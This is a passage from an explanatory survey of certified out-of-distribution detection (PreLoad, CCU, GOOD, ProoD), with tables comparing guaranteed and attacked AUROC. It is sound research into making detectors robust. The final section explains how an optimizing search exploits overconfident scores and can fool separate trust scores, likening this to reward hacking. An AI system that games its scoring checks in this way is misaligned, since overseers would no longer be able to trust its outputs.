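Rashid and colleagues tested both situations. For far-away inputs, they multiplied random noise by 10,000, which puts it well outside the range of real images. They also used six sets of more realistic outliers, including photographs and ordinary noise. The table shows the percentage of outliers that passed a threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images.

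| Method | CIFAR-10, far away | CIFAR-10, realistic | CIFAR-100, far away | CIFAR-100, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100.0 | 51.1 | 100.0 | 77.2 |
| Density model on final features | 0.0 | 38.0 | 0.0 | 66.0 |
| Outlier Exposure | 100.0 | 11.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Extra class with an ordinary logit | 20.0 | 5.7 | 20.0 | 27.5 |
| PreLoad | 0.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 25.9 |

The density model rejected all the far-away inputs but accepted many realistic outliers. Outlier Exposure did the opposite on CIFAR-10. PreLoad did well on both, but on realistic outliers it was about as good as an extra class with an ordinary logit. Its success on realistic outliers therefore seems to come from training an extra class on outliers, while the squared features provide the guarantee for far-away inputs.

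CCU's guarantee has the same weakness. A sum of bell curves is too simple to distinguish a picture of an unknown animal from a picture of a known one. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, tested a CCU digit classifier on handwritten letters. It separated the letters from digits with an AUROC of 92.9%, but the AUROC fell to 3.1% when they made small changes to the letters, chosen to raise the classifier's confidence.

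### Low confidence in a small region around an outlier

Bitterwolf and colleagues wanted a guarantee that also covers outliers closer to the training data. Their method, Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection (GOOD), limits confidence on every image that differs from a given outlier by at most ε in each pixel, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

To find the limit, they calculate the range of values each unit in the network can take. Suppose two pixels a and b have values of 0.5 and 0.2, and each can change by up to 0.1. A unit that computes 2a − b then has a value between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this for every layer gives an upper limit on the difference between any two logits. If there are ten classes and no logit can exceed another by more than 0.5, confidence is at most 0.155.

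The true maximum may be much lower than this limit. For example, if two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero. But the calculation treats them as independent and only shows that the difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2. This error tends to build up from layer to layer, so GOOD uses fairly shallow networks.

GOOD trains on outliers from a large collection of web images and penalises the upper limit on confidence near each outlier, instead of the confidence on the outlier itself. In one example, it guaranteed that confidence stayed below 22.7% on every image within 0.01 of a picture of a chimpanzee, for a classifier whose minimum possible confidence was 10%.

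The table compares GOOD with Outlier Exposure. The second-to-last column shows the AUROC after a search for changes to the outliers that raise confidence. The last column shows the AUROC that the upper limits guarantee however the outliers are changed. GOOD-80 applies the penalty to the upper limit for only the easiest 80% of the training outliers.

| Training data, test outliers and method | Accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC after search | Guaranteed AUROC |
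|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, letters: Outlier Exposure | 99.4% | 92.7% | 50.9% | 0.0% |
| Digits, letters: GOOD | 98.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |
| House numbers, CIFAR-100: Outlier Exposure | 95.5% | 100.0% | 60.2% | 0.0% |
| House numbers, CIFAR-100: GOOD | 96.3% | 99.0% | 97.7% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100: Outlier Exposure | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100: GOOD | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |
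| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100: GOOD-80 | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |

The guarantee was strong for house numbers, which look very different from the outliers. On CIFAR-10, it came with worse detection of unaltered outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues explain that the web images still included some from CIFAR-10's own classes, so the network could only satisfy the penalty by lowering confidence on familiar images too. The guarantee was also hard to achieve for the letters, partly because the allowed changes were large, up to 0.3 per pixel.

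GOOD lowered the digit classifier's confidence on letters. Its average confidence was 98.4% on digits and 27.1% on unaltered letters, compared with 87.9% on letters for Outlier Exposure and 91.5% for ordinary training.

If a familiar image lies within the region around an outlier, a network cannot have both a low limit on confidence across that region and high confidence on the familiar image. The learnability theorems have a similar condition, that a gap must separate familiar inputs from outliers. The calculation proves a limit for each image separately, so the limit for a new outlier may not be low, and only tests can show how often the limit is useful.

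Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, combined both kinds of guarantee in a method called ProoD. A small separate network, the discriminator, estimates the probability that an input is familiar. This probability takes the place of w in CCU's formula. If its upper limit in a region is q, confidence there is at most

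1/K + (1 − 1/K) q

With ten classes and q = 0.2, the limit is 0.28, no matter how confident the main classifier is. Only the discriminator has to be shallow, so the classifier can have any design. Because the weights in the discriminator's last layer are all negative, q falls to zero far from the training data in nearly every direction.

On CIFAR-10, ProoD had an accuracy of 95.0%, the same as ordinary training. With house numbers as outliers, its AUROC was 98.3% and its guaranteed AUROC was 53.3%. Outliers that resemble the training data remained difficult to detect and to cover with a guarantee. For a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 as outliers, ProoD's AUROC was 76.6% and its guaranteed AUROC was 17.3%, while ordinary training had an AUROC of 77.7% with no guarantee.

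Meinke and colleagues found that no method at the time, including ProoD, could guarantee a useful rejection rate for altered outliers with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. ProoD also needs suitable outliers for training.

Proofs are valuable because tests can miss failures. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests, a CIFAR-10 network trained with ACET still had an AUROC of 88.0% on house numbers after a search for changes to the images that would make it confident. Meinke and colleagues searched more thoroughly on another ACET network, which had a different design and was trained with different outliers, and its AUROC fell to 4.6%. Proofs also matter for security, since people may deliberately alter outliers to get past a detector. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) argues that such cases call for methods with formal guarantees.

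### When a system searches for high scores

Search can expose overconfidence even without an attacker. If a system generates thousands of candidate designs and picks the one a network scores highest, it will tend to pick one whose score is too high, much as in reward hacking.

Searching for high outputs is especially risky if the output also serves as the confidence estimate. Any mistake that raises the output also raises the confidence, so the search finds confident mistakes. A separate trust score could still be low for these mistakes, because the search did not optimize for it.

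But a separate trust score may only delay the problem. Suppose it catches each overrated candidate with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. If there are ten such candidates, the chance of catching them all is only 11%. Otherwise, a search for the highest output among the accepted candidates will choose one that the score missed.

Keeping the trust score separate from the confidence offers little protection if the search can also raise the trust score. Meinke and Hein searched regions around 200 noise images for inputs that each method's own score would rate as familiar. For classifiers trained on five datasets, the Mahalanobis score failed on every noise image, meaning that the search found an input that scored as more familiar than a typical familiar image. A score based on the variation between runs of Monte Carlo dropout failed on 73% to 100% of them. CCU never failed, although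 its score is the confidence itself. The comparison favours CCU because Meinke and Hein chose regions where they had already proved that its confidence was low, but it shows that separate scores can fail badly.

These experiments do not directly test a search that raises only the classifier's output. Testing that would require searching without using the trust score and then checking whether the score flags the results.

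GOOD's results on house numbers further suggest that an uncertainty estimate can resist search even when it is also the model's output. ProoD shows how a separate discriminator can help when its probability has a proven limit. The search used to test ProoD targeted the final confidence, which depends on both the classifier and the discriminator. It could make the classifier confident, but it could not push the discriminator's probability above the limit. With house numbers as outliers for CIFAR-10, the AUROC after the search was 54.1% with ProoD and 0.0% with Outlier Exposure.
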